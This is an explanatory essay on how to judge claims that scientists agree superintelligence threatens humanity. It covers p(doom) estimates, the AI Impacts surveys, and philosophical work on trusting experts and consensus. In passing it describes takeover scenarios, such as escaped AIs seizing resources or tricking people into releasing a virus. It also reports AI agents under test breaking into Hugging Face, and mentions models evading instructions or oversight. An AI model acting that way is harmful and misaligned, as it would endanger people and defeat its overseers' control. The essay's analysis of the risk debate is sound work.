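# Do scientists agree that superintelligence threatens humanity? Expert labels, surveys and consensus claims in the AI risk debate

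## What the claim "leading scientists warn" can mean

Artificial intelligence researchers have argued for decades over whether machines more capable than people could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. In September 2026 the argument spread far beyond the field, and journalists, campaigners and politicians began citing scientists to support claims of danger. A typical example is *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, which the American news site Semafor published on 10 September.

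Semafor named two pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom the press calls a "godfather of AI", had told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Christiano once led research at the AI company OpenAI on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and added that "most people could die". Of the two, only Hinton was strictly talking about extinction, since Christiano did not say that everyone could die. The warning they backed came from Anthropic, another AI company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned.

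A reader could come away from that headline believing any of four things:

- (a) Some eminent AI researchers warn of human extinction.
- (b) Most AI researchers give such a catastrophe a probability that is not negligible.
- (c) Most AI researchers rank it among their main worries about AI.
- (d) The field has concluded from evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably be catastrophic.

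Semafor's report supports (a). The other three may be true or false, but quotations from two people cannot show which.

Campaigns and speeches use similarly loose wording. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* attributes the concern to "hundreds of the top AI scientists", without giving a total to compare that number with. Senator Bernie Sanders told a Washington gathering on 15 September that AI might surpass human intelligence, "as many scientists believe could happen", and would then escape human control. Brumfiel (2026) played the clip on public radio in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. As worded, Sanders's statement attributes to scientists only the belief that AI could surpass human intelligence. The escape from control is his own prediction, though a listener could easily attribute it to the scientists too.

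### What would support each reading

For (a), names and quotations are enough, provided that the people work in the field and really did speak of extinction. This standard is easy to meet, and the opposite claim meets it too. Yann LeCun, another celebrated pioneer, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A headline saying that leading scientists play down the danger would therefore be just as accurate. Experts who are grouped together because they warn of extinction can also differ widely on how likely it is. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) includes both Hinton, with his estimate of one chance in ten, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. The article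 does mention that its experts disagree about the odds.

Supporting the word "most" in (b) requires a survey of a clearly specified population. Anyone who asserts (b) should also give the probability below which they consider the risk "negligible". Axios described researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of extinction, but one in a billion is non-zero, and few scientists would put the chance of something so hard to rule out at exactly zero. A 10% chance is quite different, though Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observed that such a figure inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while hardly anybody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

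An estimate of how likely extinction is can't settle (c), because (c) ranks extinction against other risks. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on AI safety, described to the news agency AFP several ways a future system might wipe out humanity. He also said he thinks the risk from human misuse is higher over the next year or two (Gulf News, *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, 2026). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) granted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but argued that researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Conversely, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% might still rank it first because the loss would be so large. Evidence for (c) therefore has to come from questions that ask people to rank extinction against other worries, such as misuse,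 lost jobs or discrimination.

Reading (d) requires much more than a poll, however large. Specialists would need to have examined a body of findings, at least partly independently of one another, and reached the same conclusion from it. Several critics doubt that such a body of findings exists. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, and Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, wants a "chain of physical evidence" before anyone legislates. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, thinks extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity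 on their own* (2026) relies largely on his view.

Russell has an answer to the demand for a mechanism. He told AFP that chimpanzees probably could not list all the ways in which humans might wipe them out. This is a good reason not to take comfort from a failure to imagine the details, but it is not evidence that the catastrophe is probable, as (d) requires. The critics' objections don't justify confidence that the catastrophe won't happen, either. Vermeer and his colleagues themselves wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", and the claim that AI will never kill everyone is hardly easier to test than the prediction that it will.

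Claims about the sceptics should be sorted in the same way. *Before Jacob Coxon, Elon Musk And Other Experts Warned* (2026), from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, called Coxon's scenario "far from consensus view", which is a claim about the whole field. A handful of doubtful professors can't establish that claim any more than Hinton and Christiano can establish the opposite.

### Superintelligence, HLMI, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

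Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term common, but others use the word differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, refers in its petition to systems that outperform "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), the MIT professor Max Tegmark gave the example of an AI, or a mass of them, smarter than all eight billion people put together. Someone could reasonably think Tegmark's version is far more dangerous than the petition's, and also further off.

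In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom used the term for something weaker in an earlier questionnaire, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they feared that "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would tie the questionnaire to particular camps. Forecasts for the two kinds of HLMI are not comparable, since "most professions" is much easier to achieve than "every task". Under both definitions, superintelligence is a further step beyond HLMI.

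An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. The definition covers a future in which people survive indefinitely under machines they no longer control, so a respondent who fears that outcome may give the same survey answer as one who expects everybody to die.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios noted in its guide to the subject that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. It listed figures of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei for a "catastrophic outcome", and 10% to 20% from Hinton. These figures are not directly comparable, because a p(doom) depends on the event,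 the deadline and the conditions assumed. Hubinger's figure concerns extinction within a decade. Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control is "way above 50%" over a few decades if nobody restrains the race. Hinton has called all such numbers wild guesses.

The condition can change the meaning of a figure entirely. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only by way of superintelligence. Then

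P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence).

Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century and a 60% chance of catastrophe if they do. A colleague puts those chances at 60% and 10%, respectively. For both, the overall risk is 6%, but only the first believes that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. A survey that asked only about overall risk could bear on (b), but it could not show even what researchers think about (d).

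### How to read a survey figure

Nobody keeps a register of all AI researchers, so survey organisers start from a substitute list, called the sampling frame, such as the authors at certain conferences or the members of a society. Müller and Bostrom used four: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The choice of list mattered because respondents from the Oxford conferences gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

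The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. It depends on whether the organisers count questionnaires that were opened, finished or kept for analysis. Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses to about 549 invitations, or 31%, but the rate ranged from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for the Oxford conferences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, and they linked the difference to participants knowing who was asking. The Oxford group made up 20% of the invitations but 42% of the answers. It was also the group most worried about catastrophe, so the survey's figures for "all experts" lean towards its view.

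A survey with a low response rate can still be roughly accurate if the people who don't reply think much as the others do. But the result can be skewed if whether people reply depends on whether they find the subject urgent or silly. Statisticians call this error non-response bias, and they can't tell how large it is from the answers alone.

Then there is the matter of which average to quote. The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order; the mean is their sum divided by their number. Imagine nine researchers who give these probabilities of human extinction from AI, in per cent:

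0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 50, 90

The fifth of the nine answers is 3%, so that is the median. The answers sum to 162, so the mean is 18%, and two people account for 140 of those 162 points. One journalist could use these answers to write, without an arithmetical error, that the typical researcher sees a 3% risk, another that researchers on average see an 18% risk, and a third that one researcher in three puts the risk at 10% or more.

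Someone with no idea which of the nine is right might sensibly give them equal weight and arrive at the mean, 18%. But the mean is a misleading description of what most of the nine believe, because seven of them gave a lower figure. The mean tends to exceed the median when many answers are close to the lowest possible value and a few are far above it. The same happens with dates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answer for the year by which HLMI would be as likely as not was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. The survey reported only means for the impact of HLMI, so the 24% and the 8% above may well be some way from the median answer in each group.

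### A short chronology, 2014 to September 2026

The worry is much older than the public warnings that journalists now cite. The mathematician I.J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. Müller and Bostrom recount a 1972 poll sent to 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

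- 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking, together with Russell, Tegmark and others, warned about superintelligent machines. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments.
- May 2023: Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence.
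- October 2025: More than 2,000 people, Hinton among them, signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported.
- July 2026: AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. More than 1,000 technology employees asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic.
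- 12–13 September: The heads of several large AI companies agreed that development should slow.
- 14 September: President Donald Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons* (2026).
- 15 September: Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.
- 16 September: This was the date Sanders had set for a private Senate briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

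## How an outsider can tell who is an expert and when agreement is evidence

A reader who finds Hinton and LeCun on opposite sides needs experts because she can't work out the answer herself, so she has to choose which of them to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts*. He compared the novice to a juror who did not see a crime and has to choose between two people who both claim that they did. The juror can at least find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether a layperson can run any similar check on experts.

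He separated being an expert from having a reputation as one. In his strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions in it correctly. Knowing more than most people is not enough. *What Do Experts Know* points out that anyone who has taken college chemistry knows more chemistry than most of the population. Public trust is not enough either. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree.

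The strong sense of "expert", which requires being largely right, is awkward to apply to superintelligence. If two pioneers hold sharply opposed views on the main question, at least one of them is largely wrong and so is not an expert in this sense, whatever he has built. Goldman also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Both pioneers can be experts in the weaker sense, which is the only one anyone can check for now.

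### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman thought that laypeople could use five kinds of evidence to judge experts: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess them (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

The arguments in this debate are unusually easy for laypeople to follow, whereas few could follow a dispute between two oncologists. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN in plain English why he expects catastrophe, in a report that Scripps News republished. He said that escaped AIs with almost any goal could achieve more of it by running more computers, and that if they didn't care about people they would transform the world into one where people can't survive. Hardly anyone can check this argument, even though it is easy to understand. Goldman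 called statements of this kind "epistemically esoteric", to distinguish them from statements whose vocabulary the layperson doesn't know. Plain language may even make outsiders feel better able to judge such statements than they are.

A layperson who can't assess the premises can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and her opponent leaves her points unanswered, that is some evidence that she knows more. Quick, polished replies are weaker evidence, because a skilled debater or a coached witness can give them without knowing much. In the AI risk debate, even a record of who answered whose points is weak evidence, because the two sides keep answering different questions. Critics argue against particular scenarios in which an AI kills everyone, and Soares replies that his worry doesn't depend on any of them. An outsider could count that reply as a successful answer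 or as an evasion.

Credentials show that other experts found someone competent in the methods and facts they consider basic to their field. A doctorate in machine learning shows this kind of competence in training models. There are no agreed methods for predicting what a superintelligence would do, so a university can't certify anyone as competent at it in the same way. Goldman's cautionary example was the mental health profession. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that its practitioners' expertise was very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

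Interests are easier to find out about, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, though, nearly everyone has something at stake, so an outsider who discounts every interested party will discount almost everyone. *Doomsday tech*, an AFP explainer carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo in September 2026, reports that some sceptics say frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment. At the time, both Anthropic and OpenAI seemed likely to go public soon. But an executive who wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to play down the danger. Safety organisations raise money by pointing to the danger, and academics who study other harms compete with them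 for attention and grants.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. He gave the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be one, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. Forecasters can't earn trust this way by predicting extinction. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, that won't refute a person who gave it a 10% chance. Outsiders can score forecasts of nearer events, such as the date by which a model will pass a certain test, but a good record on those is much weaker evidence of good judgement about the last step, from a very capable system to human extinction.

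Technical feats are a kind of track record. Goldman observed that nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing, so laypeople are right to conclude that the people who do it have special knowledge. The builders of the leading AI models have earned the same respect for their knowledge of how to build models.

### What ten warnings are worth

Agreement is the evidence to which a phrase such as "leading scientists warn" appeals. Goldman analysed it with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. When a scientist issues a warning,

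odds after = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it is not).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a scientist is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not. One warning then doubles the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of just under 2%. If ten scientists reach their conclusions independently, their warnings together multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024:99, a probability of 91%. But if nine of the ten repeat what the first one said, they would have done so whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings multiply the odds by 1, so the probability stays just under 2%.

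In general, when expert X already believes a hypothesis H, the agreement of expert Y multiplies the odds by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1. It is also 1 for someone who follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Most scientists are presumably somewhere between a reflector and an independent witness. If each of the nine later warnings multiplied the odds by 1.2, all ten together would multiply them by about 10, and a reader who started at 1% would end at 9%.

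Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people could assume independence unless they had a reason not to. Goldman rejected this because two people in the same field very often take ideas from the same third person. His caution seems right for AI, where both sides even take the word "superintelligence" from Bostrom's book.

The calculation should also include scientists who did not warn. Suppose that each scientist warns with a probability of 40% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. A warning still doubles the odds, but silence multiplies them by 60/80, or three quarters. Ten warnings from a group of fifty independent scientists therefore multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ × 0.75⁴⁰, or about 0.01. This is strong evidence against the danger, because one warning in five is what we would expect if it weren't real. In practice, scientists are often silent only because nobody asked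 them, so silence should usually count for less than this. Even so, nobody can convert a count of worried scientists, such as ControlAI's "hundreds", into odds without knowing how many scientists were in the whole group.

Goldman thought that when experts disagree, a smaller group could outweigh a larger one if its members were more reliable and more independent of one another, but an outsider seldom knows how reliable or independent they are. The essayist Richard Hanania thinks people can probably trust an expert consensus when one exists, but he concluded from the spread of AI researchers' estimates that "the field can't agree on anything".

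### Followers, shared methods and different perspectives

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argued that Goldman's principle about followers does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster. Her followers may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know her record defer to her, an outsider has more reason to trust her.

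Some invented figures show how much a follower's support can add. An outsider thinks a pioneer is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of the danger. A good judge would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, while a poor judge would warn half the time either way. The pioneer's warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by about 1.9. A colleague who has never studied the danger then supports him, and the outsider knows that she supports 80% of good judges and 20% of poor ones. Together, his warning and her support multiply the original odds by about 2.8. Coady is therefore right that followers can count. In Goldman's terms, this colleague does discriminate a little, so the two philosophers may be closer than they appear. However many colleagues like her join in, the multiplier can't exceed 4, its value if the outsider were certain that the pioneer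 was a good judge.

Jennifer Lackey argued that a follower's agreement can still be evidence if the follower thinks for himself. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses her argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, and would sometimes have caught a mistake, his agreement adds something. Barnett accepts this, but he thinks an outsider should ask how confidently she could have predicted Chad's agreement before hearing it. If she could have been certain, it adds nothing. Suppose that Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. Beth's answer alone leaves the outsider 83% confident, and a blind copy from Chad doesn't change that. If Chad reaches the same answer independently, her confidence rises to 96%, because the chance that both are right is 25/36 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36. If Chad relies only partly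 on Beth, the figure usually falls somewhere in between.

Barnett's test also covers people who have never copied anyone. He imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, and one person, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an outsider should treat the question as a toss-up. Researchers in different countries who all reason from the same argument about machines' goals are in a similar position to those millions, even if they have never met. So are sceptics who all reason from the limits of today's language models. Each person could have found fault with the shared argument, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a single opinion, but probably much weaker than the same number of independent opinions.

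Agreement between experts can be stronger evidence than their independence alone would make it. Two people who have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area will rarely agree on a wrong answer. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises an attempt to prove mathematically that groups whose members decide more autonomously are more reliable. The proof assumed that the more and less autonomous groups would agree equally often on a true hypothesis. If they would instead agree equally often on a false one, the result reverses. Experts who influence one another may be helping one another to see the truth. Wright thinks that a range of critical viewpoints is what protects a group from shared error, and that ten identical experts deciding separately would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. An outsider should be more impressed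 if a machine-learning researcher, a virologist and a security engineer all examined the case for extinction risk and found it persuasive than if three machine-learning researchers did.

### Which expertise bears on superintelligence

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do original work in a field, while people with interactional expertise can't but have spent enough time among those who do to discuss the work competently. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In one test, specialists compared his written answers to technical questions with a physicist's and failed to identify him as the outsider.

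A philosopher or a journalist can acquire interactional expertise in machine learning in the same way. A brilliant machine-learning researcher may lack even that in virology, and most accounts of how AI could kill everyone involve several fields.

On questions about deadly viruses or nuclear security, a microbiologist or a nuclear security specialist is a better guide than a pioneer of neural networks. In the CNN report that Scripps News republished, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, said he could easily imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compared making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. He said the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear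 facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons.

Soares answered that he feared an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or with something more advanced. He was not worried about AI taking existing weapons. If he is right, knowledge of present-day laboratories, nuclear facilities and AI models all matters less, and it becomes hard to say who is an expert on such a system.

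People who build models know how training works and what current systems can do, which is relevant to how soon much more capable systems might arrive. AI safety researchers have studied the problem of control most closely, and by Collins and Evans's definition they have contributory expertise in it. But many of them presumably chose the subject because they were already worried, which makes their agreement less surprising and therefore weaker evidence. Forecasters have practice putting numbers on uncertain events, and others can score their forecasts.

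None of these groups can test its ideas on a superintelligence as a virologist can test hers on a virus. An outsider would do best to rely on the people who build AI models for what the models can do, on safety researchers for how well developers can control them, and on biologists or security specialists for whether a particular attack would work. Nobody's specialism covers the probability of the whole sequence, from a capable model to a loss of control to a successful attack.

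### Who counts as a scientist

In 1983 the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists draw a line around science to gain authority, resources or independence for those inside it. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist and populariser of science John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and grounded in experiment when competing with the church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when competing with engineers.

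Both sides do boundary work in the AI debate. In the same CNN report on Scripps News, Khlaaf said that falsifiability keeps scientific claims from resembling "religious arguments", and Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". Campaigners describe the people who agree with them as top scientists. Gieryn's idea doesn't show where the line should be, so Khlaaf may be right about where she draws it even if she gains authority by drawing it there.

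Countries that license physicians generally let anyone use the title "scientist", though British law reserves a few compound titles, such as "clinical scientist", for registered health professionals. Writers and speakers call people scientists on at least six different grounds.

| Ground | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | The person completed a training in some science | Which science, and whether they have done research since |
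| Publications | Reviewers accepted their original work | Whether any of it concerns superintelligence |
| Job title | An employer chose the word | What the person actually does |
| Prize | Other specialists admired their past work | Whether that work bears on this question |
| Current research on the question | The person studies it now | Whether their methods can answer it |
| Self-description | The person identifies with science | Nearly everything else |

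A company might employ a 25-year-old without a doctorate as a "research scientist" who runs safety experiments every day. A retired prizewinner might have hundreds of papers, none on this subject. A newspaper could fairly call both scientists, although the younger one is closer to the evidence and the older one has a stronger record of general scientific judgement. For a claim about superintelligence, current research on the question is the most relevant of the six grounds, but it also takes the most effort to check.

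In a 2011 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson set out a more systematic method for laypeople to assess scientific testimony. She ranked speakers from least to most expert: laypeople, people with science degrees, scientists with doctorates in other fields, scientists trained in the field itself, those still active in its research, and leaders whom their colleagues recognise. She added checks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or earlier deceptions, and for accountability to other scientists. A responsible expert submits work to review, shares data, and doesn't keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation.

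Anderson thought ordinary people with internet access could apply these tests, and she illustrated them with global warming. Her ladder works well in that case because climate science is an identifiable field. A pioneer of neural networks is at the top of the ladder if the relevant field is machine learning, but perhaps only halfway up if it is the control of systems far more capable than any that exist. The tests of honesty and accountability are easier to apply to AI risk, because an outsider can see whether someone answers critics without first deciding which field that person belongs to.

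### When a consensus carries knowledge

Experts sometimes agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. Wright mentions that members of the expert commissions advising the Norwegian and Swedish governments can face pressure to agree, because a report has more influence if it presents a consensus.

The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) under which shared knowledge is the best explanation for an agreement. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. Their agreement must appear to rest on several lines of evidence. They must also be socially diverse, because otherwise a common background or interest might explain the agreement just as well.

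Even a shared vocabulary is hard to find in the debate about superintelligence, where two people who both give a p(doom) of 10% may have different events in mind. An outsider also needs to be careful when counting lines of evidence. An argument about machines' goals and an experiment in which a model evades its instructions can support a conclusion separately, whereas Russell's chimpanzee example illustrates an argument without adding data. Agreement would be most persuasive if it included both company employees and their academic critics, and both people who would lose from regulation and people who would gain. All of this applies equally to a supposed consensus that the danger is negligible.

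### Whether extinction probabilities are unscientific

Even if an outsider found relevant experts who had judged independently, she would still face the objection that science can't supply a probability of doom. Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability suggests this objection, and Prothom Alo quotes Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, as calling percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific".

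The objection is partly right. "AI will kill everyone by 2036" is falsifiable, because people still being alive in 2037 would prove it false, but "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036" is compatible with either outcome. A single forecast of a 10% chance of rain is too, but meteorologists make thousands of those, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days. Human extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked this way. The 10% is a person's judgement, and no observation will show that it was correct and that 2% was not.

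Evidence should still move anyone's estimate up or down. Engineers can test whether models evade oversight, and biologists can test whether models help people make pathogens. Researchers could build much of Xing's "chain of physical evidence" from such tests, although the final links would remain conjecture. The objection also counts against reassurance, including Abbass's own remark to AFP that the situation "is still controllable".

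Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers discussed below, replies differently in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future, because a government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a probability p of losing something worth L. Someone who compares expected losses should take the precaution if p × L is greater than C. Refusing it means acting as though p were less than C/L, so if the loss would be a million times the cost, refusing makes sense only when p is below one in a million. People can reasonably doubt that the precaution would work, or that anyone should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but a politician who declines to name a probability still relies on one.

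This shows that somebody has to guess, but not that AI researchers guess well. Grace concedes that their predictions are often inconsistent when the wording of a question changes, and that they differ so much from one another that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average. She claims that the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. Even that is open to dispute. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or than chance. If this holds for AI, researchers' probabilities deserve no special weight, although their reports of how their systems behave still do.

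Grace has another reason for surveying AI researchers, which holds even if they are poor forecasters. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about an existential catastrophe, which would be reassuring if it were true. A good survey can check this because what researchers believe is a matter of fact. It could also refute the claim that most of them put the risk above 1%, even though no observation could refute the 1% estimate itself.

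## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe

AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers through its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Grace leads. The survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. The percentages that campaigners and newspapers give for what "AI researchers" think about extinction often come from one of these four rounds.

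### From the invitation to the extinction question

AI Impacts sends its survey to every author it can reach who has published in certain places, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences in machine learning, a field that publishes most of its research at conferences. In 2023 the group added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Outsiders can easily check this sampling frame, but it consists of people who write technical papers, few of which concern superintelligence. It includes doctoral students with one accepted paper but leaves out safety researchers who publish only on a company's website.

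The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50, so that people with no particular wish to share their views on AI would take part too. During the design stage, test respondents said aloud what they thought each question meant as they answered.

Respondents don't all see the same questionnaire. To fit in more questions, the survey shows most of them to a random 5% to 50% of the respondents. Nearly everyone, though, answers two questions about catastrophe. One of them, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out, asks people to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other comes at the end and has three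 versions, of which each respondent sees one:

- The general version asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The control version asks how likely human inability to control future advanced AI systems is to cause the same thing.
- The hundred-year version is the general one with a deadline of 100 years.

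All three ask about an existential catastrophe, so someone who answers 10% might mean a 9% chance that everyone dies or a 1% chance.

Respondents are randomly assigned a version of the question, so the three groups should hold similar views. Grace cautiously infers from this that if the typical member of one group gives 5% to a catastrophe within a century, the typical researcher presumably gives at least 5% to a catastrophe at any time. But the answers don't always follow this logic. In 2022 and 2023, the version about losing control had a median of 10% and the general version only 5%, although losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Perhaps naming a cause made the event easier to picture. A difference between 5% and 10% in these surveys can come from small changes in the question's wording.

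### The rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023

| Round | Places of publication | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Median probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 | 5%, or 10% on the control version |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, or 10% on the control version |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% on the general version |

The 2016 figure comes from the question about five outcomes, because AI Impacts added the more direct questions later. That question assumes that HLMI exists, so it is the ESPAI question closest to one about the effects of superintelligence. The median probability of catastrophe was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. HLMI is a lower bar than superintelligence, but the typical respondent did not think that machines better than people at every task would probably be catastrophic.

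*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint that Grace and her colleagues released in January 2024, reported the 2023 round and is still the source of many of the figures in circulation. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 15% of them answered at least one question. The general version of the question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across the four questions about extremely bad outcomes, between a third and a half of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, according to AI Impacts.

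Many respondents expressed both hope and fear. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A journalist could describe those respondents as either optimistic or worried.

### The fourth round

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Its notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives the number of respondents but no results. It also describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", which can't be right, because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The detailed figures come from a press report by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published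 by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median, and the same mean to the nearest whole number.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in one of the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis.

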